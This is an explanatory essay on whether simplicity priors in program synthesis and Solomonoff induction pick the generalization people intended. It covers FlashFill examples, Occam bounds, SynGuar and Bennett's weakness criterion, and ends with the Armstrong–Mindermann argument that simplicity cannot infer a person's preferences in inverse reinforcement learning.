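# Do simplicity priors in program synthesis select the generalization humans intended?

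## Learning a program from examples, and what counts as simple

Inductive program synthesis automatically constructs a computer program from examples of what the program should do. For instance, someone who wants only the surnames from a column of full names types "Lovelace" beside "Ada Lovelace". The system looks for a program that turns "Ada Lovelace" into "Lovelace", then runs it on the rest of the column. When a user supplies the input-output pairs, as here, researchers call it programming by example. The best-known product of this work is FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel. Gulwani and Jain write in *Programming by Examples* that 99 percent of computer users cannot program. Most of these people can still show what they want.

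The idea of learning a program from examples dates from the 1970s. In the university lecture notes *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, Solar-Lezama (2018) divides the problem into finding a program that matches the examples and knowing that it is the one the user wanted.

To narrow the search for a program that matches the examples, a system uses a domain-specific language, a small programming language that limits which programs it can build. A language for editing text might offer only ways to cut out part of a string, join strings and insert fixed text. The system can then try programs in order of size, smallest first. This becomes too slow once the language allows many constants, so practical systems also work backwards from the output. If the output is "Lovelace, Ada" and the outermost operation joins two strings, the system splits the output at each possible point and looks for a smaller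 program to produce each part.

Search usually finds too many consistent programs, meaning programs that give the right output on every example supplied. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) describes an Excel user who wanted "Mr." in front of every name and gave one example, "Roger" to "Mr. Roger". More than ten million programs in FlashFill's language fit that example. Some of them copy the "r" of "Mr." from the last letter of "Roger", and would turn "Simon" into "Mn. Simon". In a general-purpose language such as Python, infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples but give different outputs on other inputs (Chan and Cotterell, 2026, *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*).

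Only some of these programs are useful. The intended rule is the one that the person who gave the examples had in mind, on all the inputs that person cares about. An unintended rule is a consistent program that departs from the intended rule on at least one of those inputs. Because both fit the examples, the system needs another basis for preferring one program, usually simplicity.

### Turning length into weight

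Simplicity is commonly measured by description length, the number of bits needed to write a program in a chosen language. In *Sampling for Bayesian Program Learning*, Ellis, Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum give each program of L bits a weight proportional to 2^(−L). Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Such a weighting is called a simplicity prior because it favors shorter programs and is fixed before anyone looks at the examples.

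The power of two comes from coding theory. Only two strings are one bit long and only four are two bits long, so short codes are scarce, as are large probabilities. At most two outcomes can have a probability of 1/2 or more, and at most four can have a probability of 1/4 or more. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, treats this correspondence as the most important observation in the subject. If no program's code is the beginning of another's, the weights add up to at most 1 and behave as probabilities. A code's lengths are meaningful only if the code is chosen before the data are seen. Otherwise, anyone could devise a code that writes exactly those data as a single "1" and declare them simple.

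Examples then act as a filter. A program that gets any example wrong drops to zero. Each consistent program keeps its weight, and dividing by the total weight of the survivors gives its posterior, the share it holds once the examples are in:

P(p | examples) = 2^(−L(p)) / Σ 2^(−L(q)), where the sum runs over all consistent programs q.

Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, credit the scheme to Ray Solomonoff and say it uses Bayes's rule to combine two old maxims, Epicurus's to keep every explanation that fits the facts and Ockham's to prefer the simplest. Each example either rules out a program or leaves its weight unchanged, so the prior alone determines the relative weights of the programs that fit all the examples, however many there are.

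### One surname, three rules

In a toy language, three rules turn "Ada Lovelace" into "Lovelace". "From the fifth character on" takes 4 bits to write, while "second word" and "last word" take 5 each. These lengths are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for real ones. The rules' weights are 1/16, 1/32 and 1/32, which total 1/8, and each rule's posterior probability is its share of that total.

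| Rule | Length | After "Ada Lovelace" | After "Alan Turing" too | The same, if counting from the end costs 2 bits more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the fifth character on | 4 bits | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Second word | 5 bits | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Last word | 5 bits (7 in the final column) | 25% | 50% | 20% |

After one example, the rule that counts characters has the most weight, but it fails on almost everyone's name, turning "Grace Hopper" into "e Hopper". The prior is still useful because it nearly rules out a program that ignores its input and prints "Lovelace". That program also fits the example, but spelling out eight letters at about 5 bits each takes about 40 bits, so it gets roughly one part in 69 billion of the weight of the 4-bit rule.

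Now the user adds an example with input "Alan Turing" and output "Turing". The fifth character of "Alan Turing" is the space, so the character-counting rule returns "Turing" with a space in front and no longer fits. Description length can also cover a program plus its exceptions, which is how the method handles data that contain mistakes. But the patched rule, "from the fifth character on, but print 'Turing' for Alan Turing", takes the original 4 bits plus about 30 for the six letters, while the two rules about words tie at 5 bits each.

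The tie breaks if the designer of the language makes counting from the end of a string take 2 more bits than counting from the start. "Last word" then takes 7 bits, so its weight falls to 1/128 against 1/32, and "second word" holds 80 percent of the posterior even though nothing about names has changed.

Both rules may fail on "Vincent van Gogh". One returns "van" and the other returns "Gogh", but someone who wants surnames would want "van Gogh", because the particle is part of the surname in Dutch. "Last word" would be right for a librarian who wants the word a Dutch catalogue files the painter under, which is "Gogh". The intended rule depends on the user's purpose, which the column of names doesn't show.

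### Too few examples, misleading lengths, a missing rule

The errors in this small story have different causes and call for different repairs.

The character-counting rule survived because there were too few examples. Singh and Gulwani's collection includes a similar case, in which a user wanted the city from each address and supplied only "Cambridge". A program that takes the third alphabetic word gets Cambridge right but returns "Los" for the address in Los Angeles. More examples help only if the unintended rule gets them wrong. Adding "Tim Berners-Lee" to the surname task, or a hundred other names with three-letter first names, would not have ruled out the character-counting rule, because Ada also has three letters.

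Gulwani and Jain measured how much a second example helps on 640 tasks from real customers. The shortest program was right on 37 percent of the tasks with one example and 69 percent with two. Random choice during the search was right on 22 and 60 percent. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the second example ruling out wrong programs, and the preference for brevity added a smaller amount.

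The 80 percent for "second word" also comes from a language that makes the wrong rule short. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and a designer who provides a ready-made operation shortens every program that uses it. Some systems change their own language as they learn. DreamCoder, a program learner that stores useful fragments from solved tasks in a library, defines its prior relative to the current library. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021) notes that this amounts to a description-length prior, so what counts as short changes as the library grows. The invariance theorem limits how much lengths can differ between two general-purpose languages, but Grünwald warns that it offers little assurance for small samples, where the choice may depend on arbitrary details of syntax.

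In a well-chosen language, the shortest program that fits the examples can be the one the user intended. Solar-Lezama gives a small language for lists in which the shortest program that turns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 into 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 correctly reverses any list. But the language also has a built-in sort. If a user who wants reversal gives the example of turning 7, 4, 3 into 3, 4, 7, sorting also fits, and it is a much shorter program.

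Sometimes length doesn't distinguish between the programs that fit an example. Gulwani and Jain consider a user who wants to extract years from bibliographic entries and starts with "Missing page numbers, 1993". "First number" and "last number" both return 1993, and nothing in the structure of the two programs favours the right one. On the next entry, "64-67, 1995", "first number" returns 64, while "last number" correctly returns 1995.

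The toy language has no rule that handles "van Gogh". Adding "everything after the first word" would fix that name but break "John Stuart Mill". A more complex rule could start at the first lower-case word, if there is one, and otherwise take the last word. It handles both names but shortens "Gabriel García Márquez" to "Márquez". In a comment on a draft guide to personal names, Cowan (2011) called automated name parsing "very error-prone" because a three-word name does not show where the family name starts. The guide's publisher, the web standards body W3C, adds cases where that question does not really apply. In "Björk Guðmundsdóttir", the second word describes whose daughter she is and is hardly a family name in the Western sense, a distinction that no combination of "first", "second" and "last" can express.

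The obvious way to supply a missing rule is to enlarge the language. A richer language covers more tasks, but it also contains more programs that fit the examples for each task. Singh and Gulwani observe that users therefore have to give more examples.

The causes also overlap in other ways. The character-counting rule ranked first after one example partly because it was slightly shorter than its rivals, and "John Stuart Mill" with the answer "Mill" would eliminate "second word" however program length is measured. Distinguishing the causes still helps in choosing a remedy. A well-chosen example resolves an ambiguity, and changing the language can correct a bad ordering, but if the intended rule is missing from the language, more examples can at best reveal that it is missing. Given "Vincent van Gogh" with the answer "van Gogh", the toy system would find no consistent program and could report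 that. Without that example, it returns some other rule and reports success.

### Why the error goes unnoticed

In all these errors, the unintended rule fits every example the user supplied, because a program must fit them to be a candidate. Checking the program against those examples therefore can't reveal the error. The program also doesn't crash or print a warning, so the user may not notice a "van" among 800 rows of plausible surnames.

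The 80 percent posterior for "second word" comes entirely from program lengths, and nobody has counted how often people who give two such examples mean the second word, so it offers less protection against a wrong guess than it appears to. Chan and Cotterell prove that such a figure is the exact probability of success provided that the target occurs as often as the prior assumes. Their system takes its prior from a language model instead of program length and asks the user about further inputs, which considerably narrows the set of candidate programs. But it still returns a wrong program whenever one with more prior weight than the target agrees with every answer the user gives.

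Users can read a program as well as its outputs, so they may catch a mistake before any row goes wrong. Someone who reads "second word", for example, may think of van Gogh. Gulwani and Jain stress that users can read and edit the programs their systems learn, unlike the models that much of machine learning produces. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, make a similar case for programs in the form of logical rules. In one example, a system sees "machine" with "e", "learning" with "g" and "algorithm" with "m". It can then produce two rules that a reader can check. If a string has only one character, that character is the last one. If it has more, its last character is the last character of whatever follows the first.

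Whether people read such rules correctly has to be tested by experiment. Hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems are a harder case because they combine neural networks with symbolic programs or logical rules. For example, a network might extract names from scanned forms and pass them to a program that returns the last word of each name. The program is one line long, but the network consists of many numbers that people can't read the way they can read the program.

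How often does preferring the simplest program yield the rule a person had in mind, and when does it yield a different one without anyone noticing? And do systems that combine neural networks with symbolic programs make it easier for people to understand what a machine has learned and to verify that it does what it should?

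## Theory: what is guaranteed for short programs

A program's generalization error is the share of new inputs on which it gives the wrong output. Learning theory can put an upper bound on this error if the examples are drawn independently at random from the same distribution as the inputs on which the program will later run. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved the best-known bound of this kind in *Occam's Razor* (1987), and the proof takes only a few lines.

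### From luck to a ceiling on error

Suppose a program is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs. It gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and all m independent examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). A program that is wrong on 5 percent of inputs passes three examples 86 percent of the time, but 100 examples only about 0.6 percent of the time.

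So enough examples will rule out almost any single bad program, but a language contains so many that a few may pass by luck. The proof therefore allows a total probability of δ, for instance 5 percent, that any bad program passes, and assigns each program of L bits a share of δ × 2^(−L). The weights 2^(−L) of all programs add up to at most 1, so the shares add up to at most δ.

A program uses up exactly its share when e^(−εm) = δ × 2^(−L). Solving for ε gives

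ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

A program whose error exceeds its own ε passes all m examples with probability less than its share of δ. The shares sum to at most δ, so the probability that at least one such program passes is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent program of L bits, including whichever one the system returns, has error at most (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

The 1987 version counts programs instead of bits. As Wang, Baluta and colleagues (2021) restate it in *SynGuar*, a set of |H| programs requires more than (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. For 2^L programs, ln |H| = L ln 2, so the two formulas agree.

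For a program of 40 bits and δ = 0.05, L ln 2 is 27.7 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, for a total of 30.7. Bringing the bound on the error down to 5 percent takes 30.7/0.05, or 615 examples, and each further bit adds about 14. With three examples the bound is 30.7/3, or 1,024 percent, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100 percent. A shorter program doesn't help, because even a program of zero bits would have a bound of 99.9 percent.

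Actual error can be far below the bound. In Gulwani and Jain's tests, the shortest program was right on 69 percent of tasks after two examples, too few for the bound to guarantee anything. The bound therefore can't explain that success. Presumably the shortest program was often right because the language's designers made the things users tend to want expressible as short programs.

### What the proof uses

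The proof does not require the intended rule to be short. It would still hold if a designer reassigned the codes so that bizarre programs took 5 bits each and "last word" took 300. The guarantee depends only on the fact that few programs can have short codes. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, traces this observation to Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis". Daniel Herrmann made the same point in 2020 with an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which picks from a small set of complicated hypotheses and has a parallel guarantee.

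The shuffled code would be useless for a different reason. The system would rarely find a short program that fitted hundreds of real examples, so it would have to return a long one with a loose bound. Choosing a code means guessing which rules people will want. The theorem doesn't help with that guess, though it limits the damage if the guess is wrong.

The code still has to be fixed before anyone sees the examples. If someone saw 100 examples and then gave a one-bit code to a program that memorizes them and gets every other input wrong, the formula would put that program's error at no more than 3.7 percent.

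Random sampling matters as much, and the examples in a spreadsheet are usually not a random sample. A user tends to type answers for the top few rows, and a sorted column may open with a run of similar names. Even a valid guarantee of at most 5 percent error allows 40 wrong surnames in a column of 800, and those 40 could include every name with a "van" in it. Sterkenburg cautions that the probability in the guarantee describes how often the procedure succeeds over many possible samples, not how likely it is that the program produced from one particular sample is good.

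### Counting the programs that remain

Wang and colleagues built the bound into working synthesizers. Their system, SynGuar, does not use a ranking by length. It counts how many programs in the language still fit the examples, takes more examples until that count is small, and then calculates how many more it needs.

In their main illustration, the program has to find the first four words of a string and put commas between them. After one example, about 10^42 programs fitted, and the formula gave a requirement of 2,018 examples. After 12 examples, only 18 programs were left. For an error of at most 5 percent with 98 percent confidence, the formula then gave (ln 18 + ln 50)/0.05, or 137 more examples, for a total of 149. Without such a count, the synthesizer returned wrong programs. Given two examples, it took the first two characters instead of the first word, because both strings happened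 to have two characters before the first separator. It was still returning a wrong program after nine examples.

SynGuar can count programs after looking at 12 examples and still follow the rule about fixing everything in advance, because it applies the bound only to the 137 fresh examples, which it draws after the list of 18 programs is fixed.

Wang and colleagues tested two versions of SynGuar. On 16 common string tasks, such as changing a date format or abbreviating words, the first version needed 197 examples on average and found a program equivalent to the target in 94 percent of 512 runs. The same synthesizer did so in 34 percent of runs when given four random examples. On 59 tasks from a standard benchmark, the second version needed 357 examples on average and was right in 90 percent of runs, against 68 percent with four random examples. These comparisons measure the value of more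 examples but don't test whether shorter programs are better.

The inputs were also random strings of letters, digits and punctuation, and a finished program supplied the correct outputs. This suits tasks such as reverse engineering, where a machine can answer hundreds of queries, but a person with 800 surnames to type is unlikely to type 149 of them as examples. A system that chooses which inputs to ask about can work with fewer examples, but Wang and colleagues point out that such systems offer guarantees only by assuming that the language contains the target or that some prior describes it.

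The second version did gain something from trying simple programs first. It searched for a program with no "if", then for one with a single "if", then for one with two, and it divided δ equally among the three searches. For one target, 213 examples were enough to certify a program with no "if". Certifying a program took about 1,300 examples from the set with one "if" and 2,400 from the set with two, because those sets are much larger.

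### What kind of simplicity the theory supports

That saving comes from the simplicity of a whole set of programs, which is the kind of simplicity Sterkenburg defends. The 2024 paper concerns statistical learning theory, which covers yes-or-no classification and allows noise in the examples. A learner starts with a class of rules and picks the one with the fewest errors on the sample. The class counts as simple if it has a low Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a rule for every possible pattern of yes and no. A class that can match any pattern will also match noise, so a good fit proves little.

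The VC dimension of a class need not match how simple its formulas look when written down. The curves sin(αx) have a single adjustable number, α, yet for any n, some set of n points can be separated in every possible way by varying α, so the class has infinite VC dimension. A class of ten very long formulas has a small VC dimension. The main advantage of VC dimension over description length is that it doesn't depend on how the rules are written.

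Vapnik and Chervonenkis's central theorem is that a learner can have a guarantee that holds for any data distribution exactly when the VC dimension of its hypothesis class is finite. The lower the dimension, the fewer examples the guarantee needs. Sterkenburg bases a means-ends argument on this theorem. Anyone who wants assurance that performance on the sample reflects performance on new inputs has to keep the class simple, and since it is reasonable to want that assurance, there is a reason to prefer a simple class.

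The guarantee covers only finding a rule nearly as good as the best one in the class, and even the best may be poor. The simplest possible class has one rule, which leaves nothing to learn, but that rule may be wrong. In program synthesis, the class is the set of programs the domain-specific language can express. The toy language for surnames had excellent guarantees, but none of its programs could handle "van Gogh". Designers therefore have a reason to keep the language small, but the guarantee doesn't determine what it should include.

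In a second paper, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) extends the argument to trading fit for simplicity. The learner starts with a sequence of classes of rules, such as straight lines, then quadratic curves, and gives each class a weight before seeing any data. It then picks the rule with the lowest sum of errors and a penalty, which grows with the VC dimension of the rule's class and shrinks as the class's weight increases. Minimizing the total description length of a program and its exceptions involves a similar trade, since a short program that is slightly wrong can beat a long one that fits all the data.

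According to Sterkenburg, the guarantees hold only for a series of classes chosen before seeing the data. This rules out drawing a wild curve through every point afterward and declaring it a class of its own, with almost no penalty. But the theory gives no reason to prefer one series chosen in advance over another. Treating the straight lines as a separate class strengthens the guarantee if the learner ends up with a line and weakens it otherwise, and nobody knows in advance which will happen. Sterkenburg therefore claims that there is a reason to trade fit for simplicity even if the truth is not simple, but this reason does not justify any particular ordering of rules from simple to complex.

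A system that returns the shortest consistent program instead chooses one program among many that fit the data perfectly. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) examine the same step in explanations of deep learning. Large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data, and a popular explanation is that training selects the simplest of the networks that fit. They object that the classical theorems concern classes of models, and that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model, as these explanations use the term, to good generalization. They argue that the word "simplicity" hides this gap.

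The bound with L assigns a lower ceiling to a shorter program only because that program belongs to a small group chosen in advance. The shuffled code shows that any other group of the same size could have been chosen and given the same ceiling, so the bound is not the missing theorem.

### One prior for every computer

All these guarantees depend on somebody's choice of code or class. Ray Solomonoff's proposal of 1964 seems to offer a way out, a prior over everything that a computer could possibly generate. It uses a universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other computer, and it deals with sequences of bits. The weight of a sequence x is

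λ(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over the programs p that make the computer print x, with or without more bits after it, leaving out any program that merely adds unused bits to another. Roughly speaking, λ(x) is the probability that the computer prints x when coin flips supply its program. To predict the next bit, one divides the weight of x followed by 1 by the weight of x.

This predictor learns every computable pattern. If a program of L bits generates the sequence, the predictor gives the bit that actually comes next a probability of one half or less at most L times. This is because the weight of what has appeared so far starts at no more than 1, drops by at least half with each such failure, and never falls below 2^(−L). A 40-bit pattern can therefore cause at most 40 failures, however long the sequence runs, and this bound doesn't require random sampling. But all 40 could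 come at the start, so the bound again guarantees nothing after three observations.

The prior still depends on which universal computer one picks. The standard answer is the invariance theorem, which *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) proves briefly. A program written for computer A can run on computer B if a description of A is put in front of it. That description has a fixed length of c bits, so the shortest program for any sequence is at most c bits longer on B than on A. The same reasoning works in the other direction. If c is 1,000, the choice of computer makes little difference to the description length of a million-bit sequence, at most a thousandth of a bit per bit of data.

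With three surnames, a constant of a few bits can determine which generalization is favored. In the toy language, "second word" and "last word" each took 5 bits. A new language could use the single bit 0 for "second word" and put a 1 in front of every old program. The constant is small, because no program grows by more than one bit or shrinks by more than four. But "second word" now takes 1 bit and "last word" takes 6, so the posterior of "second word" after "Ada Lovelace" and "Alan Turing" rises from 50 to 97 percent.

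Adding a third two-word name, or even a thousandth, would not change that figure. The constant loses its influence only when an example arrives on which the rules disagree, such as "John Stuart Mill". Long sequences of data tend to include such an example, but a set of three often doesn't.

Muhlstein proves the general version. For any finite set of hypotheses that fit a finite set of data, some universal language ranks those hypotheses in any order one chooses. Choosing the simplest language doesn't solve the problem, because each language is the simplest when measured in its own terms. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains how this is compatible with the invariance theorem. The difference in description length per bit between two fixed computers disappears as the data grow, but if the data are fixed before the computers are chosen, the difference can be "literally anything".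 The second case applies to a person with three examples.

Sterkenburg also questions whether brevity explains the predictor's success. One can define the same family of priors as weighted mixtures of hypotheses, with any computable set of positive weights, without mentioning program length. The predictor succeeds in the long run because it gives some weight to every computable pattern, so here too the guarantee would hold if short programs got no special treatment.

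### Approximations that may never agree

No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every sequence. Defenders answer that a computer can approximate it, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. The prior also depends on the choice of computer, but defenders answer that any two versions of it will almost surely converge on the same predictions as data accumulate. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that nobody can give both answers at once.

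The argument rests on a construction by Hilary Putnam. For any prior that a computer can calculate, a computer can also generate a sequence that the prior fails to predict. At each step, the computer calculates which next bit has the lower probability under the prior and writes that bit, or a 0 if there is a tie. The prior therefore never gives the next bit a probability above one half, so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero.

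Two approximations of Solomonoff's prior can assign probability zero to different events, and then the convergence theorem no longer applies. Neth gives a simple example with two computable priors. One treats every bit as a fair coin flip, so it gives probability zero to the infinite sequence of all zeros. The other gives that sequence probability one. If zeros keep arriving, the first prior will always predict the next 0 with probability one half and the second with probability one, so their predictions never converge. Neither is a serious approximation of Solomonoff's prior, but Neth cites a theorem of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that covers the general case. When one prior gives positive probability to an event that another gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to the same data driving the two toward complete disagreement.

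Defenders could accept only approximations that share the same blind spots. Neth answers that this means ruling out some computable patterns from the start, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid. Defenders could also say that a reasoner's real prior is the uncomputable one and that the approximations are only tools for estimating it. Neth grants that this would solve the problem, but doubts that any physical reasoner, human or artificial, can hold a prior it cannot compute. Sterkenburg gives another reason why this reply looks weak. For any computable prediction method, one can find a universal computer and a set of limits under which the method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's prior, so the advice to approximate that prior rules out no computable method.

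Savage and other subjective Bayesians can accept all of this because they never expected a prior free of personal assumptions. Builders of synthesizers are in much the same position, since they know that a domain-specific language gives zero weight to every rule it cannot express. But they can't cite Solomonoff's theorems to defend a preference for short programs in that language, because those theorems describe a prior that no synthesizer uses.

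### The weakest hypothesis instead of the shortest

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, rejects length as a criterion for choosing hypotheses. Bennett describes the world with a vocabulary of facts, each of which either holds or doesn't. A hypothesis is a set of facts that can all hold at once, and its length is the number of facts in it. Its extension is the set of all possible statements that include those facts, and its weakness is the size of that extension, so a weak hypothesis rules out little. Bennett sums up the recommendation to choose the weakest hypothesis as "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary."

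The shortest hypothesis and the weakest can be different. Bennett's example has six possible outcomes and two hypotheses that handle the known cases equally well. One consists of the single fact z and is compatible with two of the outcomes. The other is longer, consisting of the facts j and k, but weaker, because it is compatible with four.

Bennett proves that choosing the weakest hypothesis maximizes the probability of generalizing if all tasks are equally likely. In the example, three of the six outcomes lie outside the known cases. A wider task may count any selection of those three as correct, which gives 2^3 = 8 possible selections. Bennett's formula counts the selections that contain only outcomes the hypothesis allows. Hypothesis z allows none of the three, so only the empty selection counts, which is one out of eight. The pair j and k allows two of them, so four out of eight count.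 Each additional outcome that a hypothesis allows outside the known cases doubles its count.

This result depends almost entirely on the assumption about tasks. If every selection of correct answers is equally likely, the correct answers in the known cases contain no information about the others, and the best policy is to rule out as little as possible. But people who give examples to a computer want surnames, dates and totals far more often than arbitrary patterns, so a prior that reflects those habits can do better. Bennett acknowledges that another measure may do better on selected tasks and that the proof depends on this formal model of cognition.

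Weakness also helps little in choosing between complete programs. "Second word" and "last word" each return exactly one output for every full name, so they allow the same number of input-output pairs.

Bennett's experiment is more interesting than the proof in one respect, because its tasks are far from arbitrary. Each task was binary addition or multiplication, represented as 16 strings that each combined a possible four-bit input with its four-bit output. A program received some of the strings, found the weakest hypothesis and the shortest hypothesis that fitted them, and used each to restore a missing bit in all 16. The table gives the share of trials in which each hypothesis restored every string correctly.

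| Strings shown | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest hypothesis succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest. Both extremes come from the row with six strings. The factor of 1.1 reflects 11 versus 10 percent, a difference well within the margin of error, and the factor of 5 is a ratio of two very low rates. The results for 14 strings are much more reliable, and there the weakest hypothesis was right two to three times as often.

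So a preference for brevity can do badly on an orderly task. But the experiment measured brevity in a language built from "and", "or" and "not", in which addition is a long formula. In a language with addition built in, the correct rule would take one symbol, and the shortest hypothesis might well have done best. Weakness also depends on the language, since the vocabulary determines which statements can be counted.

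## Theory: why simplicity may not reveal what a person wants

A program that extracts surnames succeeds if its outputs are right, however it gets them. The result of inverse reinforcement learning is harder to check. A machine observes what a person does and infers a reward function, which scores each action in each situation according to what the person wants. The machine can then act on those wants, ideally better than the person does. Copying the person's behavior wouldn't be enough, because it would copy their mistakes too.

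Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a simplicity prior cannot find the right reward function. They model a person's behavior as the output of a planner p applied to a reward function R. The planner turns any reward function into behavior and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. If π is the action the person would take in every possible situation, then a pair (p, R) fits the person's behavior when p(R) = π.

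That equation puts no restriction on R, because a planner that ignores its input and always returns π produces π from any reward function. For example, someone who loses at chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be good at losing.

### Two drinks and five explanations

Suppose Nora can have coffee or tea in the morning and again in the evening, and she takes coffee both times. A friend thinks she likes coffee in the morning but would be better off with tea in the evening, and that she has coffee then out of habit. This explanation pairs what she wants with how she chooses. The table compares this sensible pair with four others that fit her choices equally well. The lengths are arbitrary, and the 2^(−L) rule converts them into each pair's share of the weight.

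| Pair | Planner | Reward | Length | Share | Drinks that maximize the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Takes coffee whatever the reward | 0 for everything | 14 bits | 75% | Any |
| Greedy | Takes the drink with the higher reward | 1 for whatever she takes, 0 for the other drink | 16 bits | 19% | Coffee, coffee |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the drink with the lower reward | −1 for whatever she takes, 0 for the other drink | 18 bits | 5% | Tea, tea |
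| Sensible | Takes the better drink in the morning, repeats it in the evening | 1 for morning coffee and evening tea, otherwise 0 | 20 bits | 1% | Coffee, tea |
| Sensible, negated | Takes the worse drink in the morning, repeats it in the evening | −1 for morning coffee and evening tea, otherwise 0 | 22 bits | 0.3% | Tea, coffee |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. Each is a copy of the behavior plus a few symbols, so it is barely longer than the behavior. Under the greedy pair, every choice Nora has ever made is perfect. In a short talk, Armstrong gave "humans are fully rational" as a typical example of the simplest explanations of human behavior.

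More examples eventually distinguished "second word" from "last word", but watching Nora for another year wouldn't distinguish between these five pairs, since they all predict coffee twice a day. Offering her cocoa wouldn't help either, because the degenerate pairs could include whatever she did in their copy of her behavior. In ordinary synthesis, a complete table of correct outputs would be enough for the user, because two programs that agree on every input are equally useful, but two pairs that agree on everything Nora does can still imply opposite ways of helping her.

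The AI researcher Paul Christiano isolates this difficulty by imagining unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even then, finding a reasonable account of what the person wants would be an open problem. A more accurate model of behavior only brings the machine closer to imitating the person. To do better than the person, the machine needs a model of which actions are mistakes, and predicting actions accurately doesn't reveal which ones those are.

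Asking Nora adds her answer to the data, but using it still requires assuming that she is sincere and knows what is good for her.

Economists face a related problem even when they assume that people choose well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts the unknowns in a standard model, which include the rewards, the person's beliefs about what each action leads to, and how heavily the person discounts the future. With two situations and two actions, the count is 11, but knowing exactly how often the person takes each action in each situation gives only two numbers.

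### Where the proof stops

Armstrong and Mindermann prove two of their claims about simplicity. Both results depend on the programming language, since a contrived language could express the sensible pair in a single symbol. They therefore call a language c-reasonable if turning any fitting pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its own negative, adds at most c bits to its description.

The proof for the degenerate pairs starts with the shortest pair that fits. Running its planner on its reward function produces the behavior, and a planner that produces the same behavior whatever the reward gives the indifferent pair. In a c-reasonable language, this conversion adds at most c bits, so the indifferent pair is within c bits of the shortest. The same reasoning covers the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. For negatives, reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back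 leaves the behavior unchanged, so every sensible pair has an opposite of nearly the same length.

How much this proves depends on c, which the paper never calculates. The paper counts a language as reasonable if c is "intuitively low enough", but even a c of 10 bits would allow large differences in weight. The propositions show that the degenerate pairs are near the top of the ranking, but not that the sensible pair is below them.

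Armstrong and Mindermann present that last step as a conjecture and give three arguments for it. First, a sensible pair has to specify every bias in detail, such as how much the last digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Second, it has to settle what counts as a bias, which cultures disagree about and individuals change their minds about. Third, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

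None of these arguments shows that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate pairs. Human behavior is very complex, and the degenerate pairs must encode all of it. Perhaps the shortest way to do that is to write a sensible planner and a sensible reward function and run one on the other. The degenerate pairs would then contain the sensible pair plus a wrapper, so the sensible pair would be slightly shorter. The sensible pair also specifies which actions are mistakes, which the behavior alone does not, but this need not make it longer, because one short program can generate both the behavior and that extra information. The conjecture that the sensible pair is longer seems plausible for Nora's two drinks, where the behavior is trivial to write down, but is much harder to judge for a whole human life.

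The result about negatives doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible pair were the shortest of all, its exact opposite would be only a few bits longer, and the difference would depend on details such as whether the language has "largest" or "smallest" built in.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent pair still scores well when the measure includes running time as well as length, because it runs about as fast as the behavior itself. Limiting only the planner's length favors the greedy pair, and limiting only the reward's length favors a reward of zero. Requiring the planner and reward to have similar lengths would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a combination that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

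In peer reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), reviewers raised some of these problems with the submitted version. One objected that the constant could be large, which would weaken the results, and that the paper had not justified its assumption about the complexity of human biases. The reply persuaded this reviewer on the second point. The same reviewer traced the paper's more general impossibility theorem to work by Tom Everitt and colleagues in 2017. That theorem implies that, without assumptions about the planner, any policy the machine adopts may fall short of the best one by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. Another reviewer complained that the paper made such strong claims about people without including an experiment with people.

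### Assumptions about people

As a remedy, Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. People must share some of them, because they constantly judge what others want and often agree. In Nora's case, assuming that people usually try to get what they want would rule out the anti-greedy pair. Assuming that her complaints about her sleep are sincere would favor evening tea.

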